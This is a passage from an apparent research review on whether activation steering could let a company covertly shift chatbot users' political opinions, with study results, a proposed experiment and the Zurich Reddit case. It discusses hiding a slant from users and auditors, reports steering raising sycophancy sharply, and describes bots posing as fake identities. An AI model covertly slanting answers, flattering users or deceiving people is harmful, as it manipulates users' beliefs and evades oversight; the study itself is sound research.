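|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree that social media harms mental health | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Social media does more good than harm for mental health | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Social media helps people stay connected | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
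| Children under 16 should not be allowed to use social media | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All five together | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08. People's beliefs about harm and about scientific opinion changed most clearly. Support for banning children from social media did not change detectably. A steered chatbot might similarly persuade its users that economists expect few job losses from a higher minimum wage without making them much more supportive of raising it.

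Velez and colleagues regard this test as similar to overt persuasion because they told participants what to discuss. But the participants didn't know the chatbot was taking a side, and that matters most for stance steering. A steered chatbot's whole answer to a question about the minimum wage would also be slanted, not just one or two added sentences. The effect in this test was about five times that of the stealth instruction on UBI and about half that of the overt conversation, although the topics and survey questions differed.

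The comparison with steering has limits. The researchers did not preregister this test. The hidden instruction also told the chatbot to search the web for favourable sources, which a steering vector might not make it do. The balanced answers the chatbot gave on instruction may differ from its ordinary ones. If its ordinary answers already leaned towards one side, steering could produce a larger or smaller change than 0.168 SD.

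### How much a determined company could achieve

Velez and colleagues found in their main experiment that brief remarks about a single policy, made during conversations about other things, changed people's views very little. They conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. The social media test shows that a hidden slant can have a moderate effect for several weeks when people discuss the topic.

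They also argue that a company could not simply slant the chatbot more strongly, because users would notice. Even the restrained instruction made the stealth group rate the chatbot as 0.13 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more biased, and made them slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The instruction raised people's suspicions about four times as much as it changed their opinions of UBI. But it did not reduce their trust in the chatbot or the number of messages they sent. In the experiments with writing assistants, most people did not notice slants that were much stronger.

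Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their design may understate what a company could do, because they tested one issue with a deliberately mild instruction and used only system prompts. The reliance on prompts may matter least. Even if further training made the hidden arguments 51% more persuasive, the largest gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, the effect would rise only from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD. A chatbot that argued for longer, or slanted its answers on many subjects, could have a much larger effect.

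Other parts of the design probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions are easy to change, paid people to keep using the chatbot, and added features that encouraged conversations about the economy. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. But participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more cautious.

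### How often people raise politics

A company that wants to slant answers without raising topics itself has to wait for users to raise them. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the US midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75%.

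Results were similar on the researchers' own platform. The midterms came up in about 0.7% of conversations there, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Economic problems accounted for 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work for another 4.5%.

If these shares applied to someone who has ten conversations a week with a chatbot, or 520 a year, about 30 of them would touch on politics, policy or social issues, but only one or two would be about immigration. A steering vector for a single issue would seldom have a relevant conversation to slant. A broad left–right vector like Tam's could slant all 30, but auditors would also have many more answers in which to find the slant.

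Few people are average in this respect, however. Many may never ask a political question, while a few ask them very often. Velez and colleagues expect the frequent askers to be the people most engaged in politics, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change.

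## What trials with steered models have shown

The experiments on slanted writing assistants and chatbots all used prompts, but thousands of people have also talked to a model that researchers steered through its activations. About 1,000 of them spent four weeks discussing British policy with it. The steering in these trials made the model warmer or colder towards the user and did not change which side it took in a debate, but the trials are still the best evidence on how steering works as an experimental treatment.

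### A vector for warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to people who talk regularly to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. They steered Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of the model Tam used, to be more or less "relationship-seeking". The model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in the user at positive steering strengths, and was formal and impersonal at negative ones.

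The researchers trained the vector on preference pairs, each with one conversation, a warm reply and a cold reply. Three language models wrote the conversations, and the researchers discarded the 11% that a fourth model rated poorly. They then split the longer conversations at each reply, which gave them 15,896 pairs for training and 245 for testing.

A difference-of-means vector captures how activations differ between two sets of texts, whether or not that difference affects what the model writes. Kirk and colleagues used a method called Bidirectional Preference Optimization, which adjusts the vector according to its effect on the replies. For each pair, it calculates:

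gain(d) = log [P(warm | h + dv) / P(warm | h)] − log [P(cold | h + dv) / P(cold | h)]

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, v is the vector, and d is +1 when the software adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it. The gain is positive if the change makes the warm reply more likely relative to the cold one. Training then looks for the vector with the lowest average loss:

loss = −log σ(β × d × gain(d))

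The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the gain is about 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.693, its value with no vector, to 0.626. When the software subtracts the vector, the loss falls only if the cold reply becomes more likely, so training makes the same vector work in both directions.

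An operator could train a minimum-wage vector this way by replacing the warm and cold replies with replies for and against a $15 minimum. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors at different layers of two Llama models and kept the one that best combined a strong effect on warmth with little loss of coherence. That vector acts at layer 31 of the 80 layers in the 70B model.

### Why steering makes a useful treatment

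Before the main trials, 297 people rated conversations at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. They used scales such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend", and judged the model's coherence. Perceived warmth rose steadily with steering strength. Coherence showed no significant linear trend between −1 and +1, so Kirk and colleagues used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 in the main trials. This check was necessary because, as Hewitt found, a greater steering strength doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour.

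Kirk and colleagues also compared the vector with prompts that described equivalent levels of warmth. Each unit of steering strength raised a model judge's warmth score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. The equivalent change in the prompt raised it by 0.78 points for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The coldest and warmest settings in the trials were two units apart, which corresponds to about 4.8 points for steering, 1.6 for prompting GPT-4o and 3.7 for prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

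The comparison shows that the researchers could produce a wide range of warmth in small steps, which they needed to see how people's responses changed with the dose. It doesn't show that steering is always stronger than prompting, because the researchers steered Llama but prompted other models. A prompt written for Llama might have worked better than the prompts did on GPT-4o.

Steered models also largely kept their style when users asked them to change it. Kirk and colleagues tested this by simulating users who made such requests midway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. At steering strengths of −1.5 and +1.5, the model's warmth score moved by less than 0.25 points on average, while the scores of prompted models dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points. Kirk and colleagues do not give figures for the weaker strengths used in the trials.

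The unsteered Llama changed its style on request about as readily as the prompted models. In any experiment that uses an unsteered chatbot as the control, some control participants may therefore get the treatment group's style by asking for it. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues mainly compared the two positive steering strengths with the two negative ones.

Resistance to users' requests could also be a disadvantage in stance steering. A user who asked for the case against a higher minimum wage and got another argument for it would probably notice that something was wrong. An operator who wanted to hide the steering might prefer a vector that a direct request could overcome. Kirk and colleagues tested only requests about style, so nobody knows whether a direct request would overcome a stance vector.

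### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session, and this proportion did not differ detectably between strengths. In a second trial, the researchers gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about five weeks later.

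The table shows the difference between the average at the two warm strengths and the average at the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
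| Whether it was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Whether AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Whether AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting companionship from AI all peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Given the calibration results, loss of coherence is an unlikely cause of the drop. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very warm behaviour made people uncomfortable, much as an almost human-looking robot can.

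The effect of a slant might peak in a similar way, but this is only an analogy, since people were reacting to the chatbot's friendliness rather than to a slant.

Some effects also changed over the month. The warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew for everyone but grew faster with the warmer models. A study of one conversation would have overestimated how much people continued to enjoy the warm chatbot and missed part of their growing attachment to it.

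People's behavior only partly matched their ratings. At the end, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately warm models, but warm models as a group did not differ significantly from cold ones.

### A steered model that changed a belief

The last result in the table is the closest to an opinion change caused by activation steering. Randomly assigned steering strength shifted people's answers to a contested question, whether AI can be conscious, by almost five points. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious.

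However, the vector made the model talk as if it had feelings and experiences, rather than argue that AI is conscious. Participants may have treated this as evidence about the chatbot they were using. A chatbot's behavior can't provide similar evidence about, for example, how a higher minimum wage would affect jobs.

The five-point difference is also between warm and cold models. The unsteered model lies between them, so warming up an ordinary chatbot probably had a smaller effect.

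In the second trial, people who had talked to a warm model once were 0.9 points more inclined to believe in AI consciousness, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief takes repeated conversations to form. But they asked these people about it only in the follow-up survey, so a single conversation may have had an effect that faded by then. They also did not assign people to the two trials at random.

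### Arguing about policy with a steered model

Half of the participants in the four-week trial (999 people) discussed British policy. They chose from 25 topics, which the researchers had drawn from polls on issues without a strong party divide. The AI always argued for the proposal under discussion. Before and after each conversation, participants rated their support for the proposal and how well informed they felt, both from 0 to 100.

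The trial therefore produced before-and-after opinions for about 19,000 political conversations with a steered model. In their article, Kirk and colleagues report how people felt about the AI but give no results for these ratings of support at any steering strength. The data could show whether warmth makes a model more persuasive when it argues the same side. In the political group, about 400 people talked to a warm model and about 400 to a cold one. Assuming the SD of 25 points used earlier and one rating per person, the difference between the warm and cold groups would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which repeated conversations would reduce.

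Even so, the ratings couldn't show what stance steering does, because the AI took the same side at every steering strength. No group had an AI that argued against the proposal or gave a balanced answer.

Warmth might not make an assistant more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that a neutral assistant without personal details about the user persuaded people most. Warmth alone reduced persuasion, but this effect was no longer significant after the analysis controlled for the length and readability of the answers. Those differences may therefore explain why warm replies were less persuasive.

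Kirk and colleagues also found that the model's rate of sycophantic answers on an automated test rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range, so the difference between participants' chatbots was probably smaller. Still, in the policy conversations, people with a warm chatbot may have heard more agreement as well as more friendliness, and agreement alone could explain part of why they felt understood.

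In a policy debate, sycophancy could raise or lower support for the proposal. The AI would confirm the views of people who already supported it, but might concede points to those who opposed it, which would weaken its case. If the two effects were about equal, average support would not change even though the vector had pushed supporters and opponents further apart.

### Steered emotion

Diallo and colleagues also showed people steered text, but had them rate short texts instead of conversing with a model. The texts came from eight steering strengths between 0 and 0.35. Steering strength accounted for about 62% of the variation in disgust ratings, 54% in fear ratings and 4% in surprise ratings, after allowing for other factors in the analysis.

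The strong results for disgust and fear did not require many examples. The researchers built their vectors from Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, including 881 for disgust and 814 for fear, compared with 5,839 for surprise. An operator might not need many texts to steer a stance either, provided the model represents that stance clearly.

These raters were probably better than ordinary users at noticing the steering, because the researchers asked them to look for emotion and excluded people who did poorly on a screening test of emotion recognition. A user reading an answer about the minimum wage has not been told what to look for or screened for the ability to notice it.

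The study did not measure whether the texts changed anyone's opinion. Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, with the facts unchanged, so their vectors were not meant to favour any position. An answer that described job losses in a fearful tone might make readers more worried about a higher minimum wage, but that would need a separate test.

### Do steered models start persuading on their own?

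Steering a model's character could make it try to persuade people without being told to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Persuasion* on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. They steered it with vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They built a fourth vector, for persuasion itself, from 36 pairs of replies in which only one reply per pair tried to persuade.

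The test had no human participants. It used 600 claims, ranging from plain facts and matters of taste to conspiracy theories and calls for serious harm. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and a model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user to believe the claim.

None of the four vectors reliably increased persuasion attempts. With the vector for making things up, attempts on conspiracy theories rose from 24% to 28%, but rates for most other kinds of claim fell slightly. Steering every layer instead of one gave similarly mixed results. The vectors for the three traits did make the model display those traits.

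Further training had a much larger effect. After Chang and colleagues trained the model on harmful replies, how often it tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 70%. Training it instead on about 1,000 honest arguments about harmless topics raised the rate to 59%. A company that trains a chatbot to sell products could therefore unintentionally make it more likely to try to persuade users on other subjects.

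The steering result is weaker evidence than the training result. Chang and colleagues tried only one small model and a few settings, and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Their measure also counted a reply that argued strongly against a claim as no attempt to persuade. On controversial claims, the unsteered model already scored 78%, which left limited room for an increase.

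A stance vector could succeed where these failed, because it doesn't have to make the model start an argument. The user has already asked about the minimum wage, so the vector only has to change which considerations the answer includes. The number of attempts to persuade also doesn't indicate how many people change their minds. Gausen makes this point about automated tests in general in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. These tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but the effect on users depends on who they are, what they already believed and how long they talk to the model. Gausen works at the AI Security Institute, which also took part in Kirk's trials, and regards randomised trials with people as the best way to measure this effect.

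### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no known published experiment has tested whether stance steering changes users' opinions. Some studies use the word "steering" more loosely. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, describes "covert incentive-driven steering" of people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had hidden incentives instead of steering vectors, so the study belongs with the experiments on prompted slant. Users' beliefs changed measurably, and a repeat with 115 people and a different model gave similar results.

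Practical difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Kirk and colleagues ran a steered model for about 2,000 people over four weeks. Its replies stayed coherent, and users could not easily undo the steering. Tam had a partisan vector for a smaller model of the same family.

Tam's two studies left open whether steering still works once a model has had chatbot training and is answering in a chat. Kirk's trials show that it does for warmth, since they used the Instruct version of Llama in ordinary conversations. Stance may be harder to move, because the Instruct model in *The Neutral Mask* stayed balanced when Tam steered it. A vector trained on preference pairs, as Kirk's was, might overcome the chatbot training, but nobody has yet reported trying one on a political stance and showing the answers to people.

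## How to test whether stance steering persuades

Researchers could run the missing experiment with an open-weight model, a stance vector and an online survey panel. The design proposed here combines methods from earlier studies of persuasion, steered chatbots and the effects of written text. Participants would read single answers instead of holding conversations, so that researchers could rate every text before participants saw it. If single answers changed opinions, a second trial could use live conversations.

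### The quantity to estimate

The experiment would estimate how far apart two groups of readers end up on the same proposition when one group reads text steered for it and the other reads text steered against it:

gap = average support after "for" texts − average support after "against" texts

If support for a $15 minimum wage averages 58 out of 100 in the first group and 52 in the second, the gap is 6 points.

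Comparing text steered in opposite directions has two advantages over comparing steered text with the model's ordinary text. If steering makes answers vaguer in both directions, the vagueness affects both groups and mostly cancels out. The difference between the groups should also be about twice the effect of steering in one direction, and detecting an effect twice as large takes only a quarter as many people per group.

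A company would steer in only one direction, though, so some participants have to read unsteered answers. Suppose these participants average 57. Then steering against the increase moved readers 5 points and steering for it moved them only 1, perhaps because the unsteered answers already favoured it.

Steering at equal positive and negative strengths may not produce equally slanted texts. Velez and colleagues had a similar problem with prompts. They gave their chatbot mirror-image instructions to argue for or against universal basic income. With the first draft of the instructions, the chatbot brought up the topic in 8 of 40 test conversations when arguing for it and in 2 of 40 when arguing against it. After they tuned the wording automatically, the rates in 100 new conversations were 30% and 23%. Researchers should set the positive and negative steering strengths separately, by checking the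 text that each produces.

### The nine groups

The proposed experiment has nine groups, or arms. Steering accounts for four of them, with a mild and a strong setting in each direction.

| Arm | What participants read | Why the experiment needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Steered for (mild, strong) | Answers written with the stance vector added | Gives one side of the gap, at two doses |
| Steered against (mild, strong) | Answers written with the vector subtracted | Gives the other side |
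| Unsteered | The model's ordinary answers | Shows how far each direction moves readers |
| Random vector | Answers written with a random vector of the same size added at the same layer | Separates the stance from the effect of disturbing the model |
| Prompted for, prompted against | Answers from the unsteered model, instructed to favour one side | Links the results to earlier experiments, which used prompts |
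| Off-topic | An answer about something unrelated | Shows how much ratings change when people simply answer the same question twice |

Velez and colleagues had participants in the off-topic arm chat about their impressions of autumn. The random arm should use several random vectors, because any one of them might overlap with a political direction.

The doses need a calibration study with human raters, like the one Kirk and colleagues ran for warmth. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on their steering scale and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama steered at a strength of 0.28. Researchers could score the political lean of chatbots already in use in the same way, set the mild dose to match it, and make the strong dose clearly larger.

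Text may also respond unevenly to steering. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steered three models to write texts for experiments. As they increased the steering strength, some features grew steadily stronger in the text, others barely changed and then jumped, and some never responded. Features from the middle layers gave the best combination of a steady response and coherent text.

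### Many topics and many texts

Most experiments on political messages use very few texts. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), reviewed 51 articles that used text as a treatment, drawn from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 97% had only one text per condition. Such an experiment can show that one paragraph persuaded people, but not that another paragraph taking the same side would.

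The choice of topics also adds error, which recruiting more people does not reduce. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across topics, an experiment on four topics has a standard error of 3 ÷ √4, or 1.5 points, from the choice of topics alone. With 36 topics, this falls to 0.5 points.

A reasonable plan would be to use 36 propositions and ten texts per proposition in each arm, for a total of 2,880 texts plus the off-topic ones. Röttger and colleagues worked on a larger scale, using 100 British propositions balanced across the political spectrum and collecting about ten ratings of every paragraph on each of 29 attributes.

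Researchers should also ask the model questions in both directions, as in Buchan's test of sycophancy, so that agreeing means supporting higher wages in some questions and opposing them in others. Otherwise, they could mistake a vector that makes the model agree for one that makes it favor higher wages.

Before the trial, blind raters would score each text for stance, clarity, evidence and tone, and fact-checkers would mark invented claims. The researchers should decide in advance what to do with garbled answers. Feldman and colleagues removed texts that a model judge had marked as invalid, which makes sense when studying one feature of the text. But an operator's users would see the garbled answers, so the main estimate of the gap should include them.

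### What participants would do

Participants would first rate their support for several propositions in a survey that also covered unrelated subjects. About a week later, each would see a question and answer about one of the propositions in a chatbot window, then rate that proposition again. The delay makes it harder for people to repeat their first rating from memory. Averaging several survey questions per proposition into an index would give a less noisy measure than using one.

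The researchers would ask whether the answer had seemed biased, and towards which side, only after collecting those ratings. Asking earlier would alert people to the slant before the researchers had measured its effect. Velez and colleagues placed "felt biased" and "trying to persuade me" in a list with neutral statements, including one about whether the conversation was easy to follow.

Their results also give a scale for judging how well a slant is hidden. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.28 SD more biased than the one that talked about autumn, but rated the chatbot with hidden instructions only 0.12 SD more biased than the ordinary one. The slant in a steered answer would be well hidden if the answer scored near 0.12, and obvious to most readers if it scored near 1.28.

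A final survey four weeks later would show whether any change had lasted. The researchers should commit to it in advance. Velez and colleagues registered a second follow-up but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so they could not estimate how long either form of persuasion about basic income lasted. They published their analysis plan before collecting outcome data and listed six departures from it, so readers can see which decisions came later.

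### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Raters scored each text's stance on a $15 minimum wage from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for). Other people read the texts and rated their own support for the policy from 0 to 100.

| | Steered text | Prompted text |
|---|---|---|
| Average stance of "for" texts | +0.75 | +1.0 |
| Average stance of "against" texts | −0.75 | −1.0 |
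| Difference in stance | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average support after "for" texts | 58 | 59 |
| Average support after "against" texts | 52 | 51 |
| Gap in support | 6 | 8 |
| Gap per stance point | 4 | 4 |

Prompting changed people's views more than steering did, but only because the prompted texts were more one-sided. Each point of stance in the text shifted support by 4 points under both methods, so steering had no persuasive effect beyond that of the text it produced.

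Suppose instead that the steered texts had moved people 9 points, or 6 per stance point. Since readers never see the activations, the extra movement would have to come from something in the text other than its stance, such as more convincing evidence, or from chance. The researchers would then check the raters' other scores for a difference that could explain it.

Dividing by stance assumes that each extra point of stance has the same effect, which may be false if very one-sided answers put readers off. Comparing the two doses gives a rough check of this assumption. A better check is to compare steered and prompted texts with the same stance rating. A method used by Röttger and colleagues could help produce such pairs. They had a model write several versions of each paragraph, then used a second model, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the version that best preserved the writer's stance.

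### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect. For a comparison of two equal groups, the standard formula is:

n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Halving d quadruples the number of people needed.

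Measuring each person's opinion before the experiment reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from what people already thought. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the first accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the last. Adjusting for the first rating leaves 36% of the variation, so the experiment needs only 36% as many people. Subtracting the first rating from the last is simpler and almost as good, requiring 40% as many people as using the last rating alone.

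| True difference | Example from Velez and colleagues | People per arm | With a baseline measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One openly persuasive conversation | 121 | 44 |
| 0.168 SD | A hidden slant on social media, while active | 556 | 200 |
| 0.1 SD | The same slant three weeks later | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of hidden remarks | 13,600 | 4,900 |

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for a survey that measures opinions carefully. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income and for other variables, and their main estimate had a standard error of 0.018 SD. Without these adjustments, groups of that size would give a standard error of about 0.04 SD. Even with them, an effect had to be about 0.05 SD or larger for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so their result of 0.034 SD was near the limit of what they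 could detect.

Comparing steering with prompting takes more people than showing that steering works. In the invented example, the two gaps differ by 2 points, or 0.08 SD with the usual SD of 25. The comparison is noisier because it uses four arms instead of two, so the formula becomes 31.4 ÷ d². That gives about 4,900 people per arm, or 1,770 with a baseline measure. Nine arms of 1,770 need about 16,000 people. If 81% complete the final survey, as in the basic income experiment, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 20,000.

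That is expensive, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested their models on almost 77,000 people. The researchers could recruit fewer people by having each one read answers on three or four topics. They could also shrink the off-topic and random arms, which that comparison doesn't use.

### Why stance is hard to isolate

Random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike, but the texts they read can still differ in more than stance. If the "for" texts also cite more studies, the gap between the groups is still a fair estimate of how steering affected readers, but stance may not be the cause.

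Fong and Grimmer illustrate the problem with invented campaign advertisements. In their example, negative advertisements reduce turnout by 8 percentage points on average. Advertisements about policy are associated with higher turnout, but only 25% of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with 67% of the rest. Simply comparing turnout between the two groups therefore shows a drop of 10.7 points, even though the researchers assigned the advertisements at random.

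They recommend measuring the other features and adjusting for them, starting with those that are common and likely to matter. Researchers who study text have an advantage because every feature that could mislead them is in the text, so they can go back and code it.

However, researchers should not adjust for features that are part of the stance. Fong and Grimmer argue that a negative advertisement's unpleasant tone is part of its negativity, so adjusting for tone would remove part of the effect they want to measure. If an answer against the minimum wage is gloomier because it describes job losses, the gloom arguably belongs to the stance, but a lost citation probably doesn't. Since people will disagree about such cases, researchers should report the gap both with and without adjustment.

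The way researchers measure stance can also create false results. If they try many rules for turning a text into a category or score on the same data, they may settle on one that fits chance patterns. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call such a rule a codebook function. To avoid this problem, they recommend developing the rule on part of the data, often half, then leaving it unchanged and using the rest once to estimate the effect. In the proposed experiment, the pilot texts and their readers could provide the data for developing the rule.

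A fixed rule can still miss an important difference between texts. Egami and colleagues give the example of two candidate biographies that both mention military service, one of which adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. A rule that records only military service would treat them the same. Similarly, a stance score would rate two answers in favour of a higher minimum wage the same, even if one insulted small business owners.

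*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) accounts for features that nobody thought to code by using the language model's own activations as a summary of each text. A small neural network learns which parts of that summary, other than the feature under study, predict readers' responses. The researchers then compare texts that are alike in those parts.

Imai and Nakamura can't adjust for the whole summary because it also contains the stance, so no "for" text would have a matching "against" text. They therefore check whether the features other than stance almost perfectly predict which side a text takes. If so, the data contain no fair comparisons.

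Steering complicates this because a steered model's activations include the steering vector. Imai and Nakamura also have a model repeat existing texts word for word and use the activations from the repetition. An unsteered copy of the model could repeat each steered answer, and its activations would summarize the words without including the vector.

Feldman and colleagues come closest to combining these methods with steering. They used autoencoder features to write 607,500 texts based on council meeting comments, political advertisements and Reddit posts, at 25 steering strengths. They simulated readers' responses with a known average effect of 5. Adjusting for a complete numerical summary of each text gave badly biased estimates. Removing the information about the steered feature from the summary before adjusting reduced the bias substantially.

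No people read those texts, and real readers may not respond as the simulation assumed. Feldman and colleagues also used the model's activations to measure how strongly a feature was present in a text, so a text could score highly even if readers saw little of the feature in it.

Adjustment cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If every answer for a higher minimum wage cites studies of earnings and every answer against it cites studies of jobs, the experiment cannot show whether the stance or the kind of evidence made the difference. Researchers would have to add texts that break the pattern, such as answers in favour that discuss only jobs.

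### Why model judges cannot replace readers

A model judge's persuasiveness ratings cannot replace a test on people, because how far an answer moves people depends partly on who reads it. The ratings also have no natural conversion into points of support, and they cannot show whether an effect lasts for four weeks. Their advantage is speed, since a judge could rate every steered answer in an afternoon.

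Model judges are useful for screening. Feldman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate the coherence of their texts from 0 to 3 because there were too many for human raters. In the proposed experiment, researchers could use a model judge to discard weak vectors before the pilot, but they would use human ratings to choose the final doses.

Human readers also disagree about a text's stance. Imai and Nakamura offer a way to estimate the effect of the stance readers perceive. Suppose 80% of people who read a "for" text think it favours the increase, and 30% of people who read an "against" text think theirs does. If support for the increase is 3 points higher in the first group, dividing 3 by the difference of 0.5 gives an effect of 6 points for perceiving the text as favourable.

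That calculation assumes that the text influences readers only through the stance they perceive. A hidden slant could violate this assumption, since it may persuade most effectively when readers think the answer was balanced. Researchers should therefore keep readers' perceptions as a separate outcome and get the stance scores from raters who don't take the attitude survey.

### Adding exposure

The average effect across all of a chatbot's users also depends on the share who ask about the topic. Suppose 8% of users ask about the minimum wage in a given month, and steered answers leave them 3 points (0.12 SD) more supportive than ordinary answers would have. Average support among all users would then be 0.24 points (about 0.01 SD) higher.

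Measuring this directly by steering a chatbot for a random half of its users and surveying everyone would be impractical. Without a baseline measure, detecting an effect of 0.12 SD takes about 1,090 people per arm, but detecting 0.0096 SD takes about 170,000. Researchers should instead estimate the share and the effect separately and multiply them.

Researchers could estimate the share of answers that steering slants by adapting the method Velez and colleagues used to predict openings for their chatbot's argument. They would rerun conversations donated by volunteers, with and without the steering vector, and have blind raters judge how many answers steering had slanted. This would also reveal slanted answers to questions that aren't openly political, such as Tam's question about where to live.

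People who would ask a chatbot about the minimum wage may respond differently from those who would not. In the first survey, participants could mark the topics they might raise with a chatbot, and the researchers could then estimate the gap only for those who marked the minimum wage. The comparison would still be fair because participants would mark their topics before being randomly assigned.

### Consent and the Reddit experiment

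An experiment on hidden slant has to withhold something from its participants. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes a case where University of Zurich researchers did not tell people they were in a study at all. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They reviewed the comments before posting them.

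The bots posted more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The news site iAfrica reported that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. It also reported that, according to the researchers' draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed.

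The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reported that they called it "psychological manipulation". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its ethics committee's approval of the project but that the principal investigator had received a warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university later said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. Reddit was considering legal action.

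The researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that the test would be realistic only if people were unaware of it, and that earlier studies had relied on artificial settings and paid participants. Their concern about realism was reasonable, because people who expect persuasion may resist it. But researchers can tell people they are in a study without telling them which version of a chatbot they have. Velez and colleagues withheld the version for eight weeks, after telling participants that they might encounter persuasive information.

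The consent form could say that the study compares several versions of an AI assistant and that some answers may be one-sided or contain mistakes. It would not name the topics or say which version each person would get. Participants should be able to leave and withdraw their data at any point. The trial should avoid issues that are about to appear on participants' ballots.

Telling participants that the answer was slanted is not enough of a debriefing. In Williams-Ceci's experiments with writing assistants, telling people about the bias afterwards did not reduce the change in their opinions. Researchers should also tell each participant which way the answer leaned, give the best arguments it left out and correct any invented facts. They should then ask for the participant's opinion again to check whether the debriefing worked.

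Explaining the slant to participants early would interfere with the effect that the four-week follow-up is meant to track. One compromise is to correct invented facts on the first day and explain the slant after the final survey. The follow-up would then measure how long the slant's effect lasts after its false claims have been corrected. Correcting them early may shorten the effect, but it avoids leaving people with false information for a month.

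### What each result would mean

Before the trial, the researchers should decide which results would count for and against the concern that a company could secretly shift its users' opinions by steering a language model.

| Result | What it would mean for the concern |
|---|---|
| Steered "for" and "against" texts move readers apart, the gap remains after four weeks, and few readers can say which way the text leaned | Strong support |
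| The gap disappears within four weeks, or appears only with texts that most readers call biased | Weaker concern, mainly about repeated use or careless users |
| Raters see a clear difference in stance and prompted texts move readers, but the steered gap is reliably below 2 points | Refuted for this vector, model and set of topics |
| Raters see no difference in stance between the steered texts | The steering failed, so the trial says nothing about persuasion |
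| Neither steered nor prompted texts move readers | Single answers may be too weak, and the researchers should test conversations |

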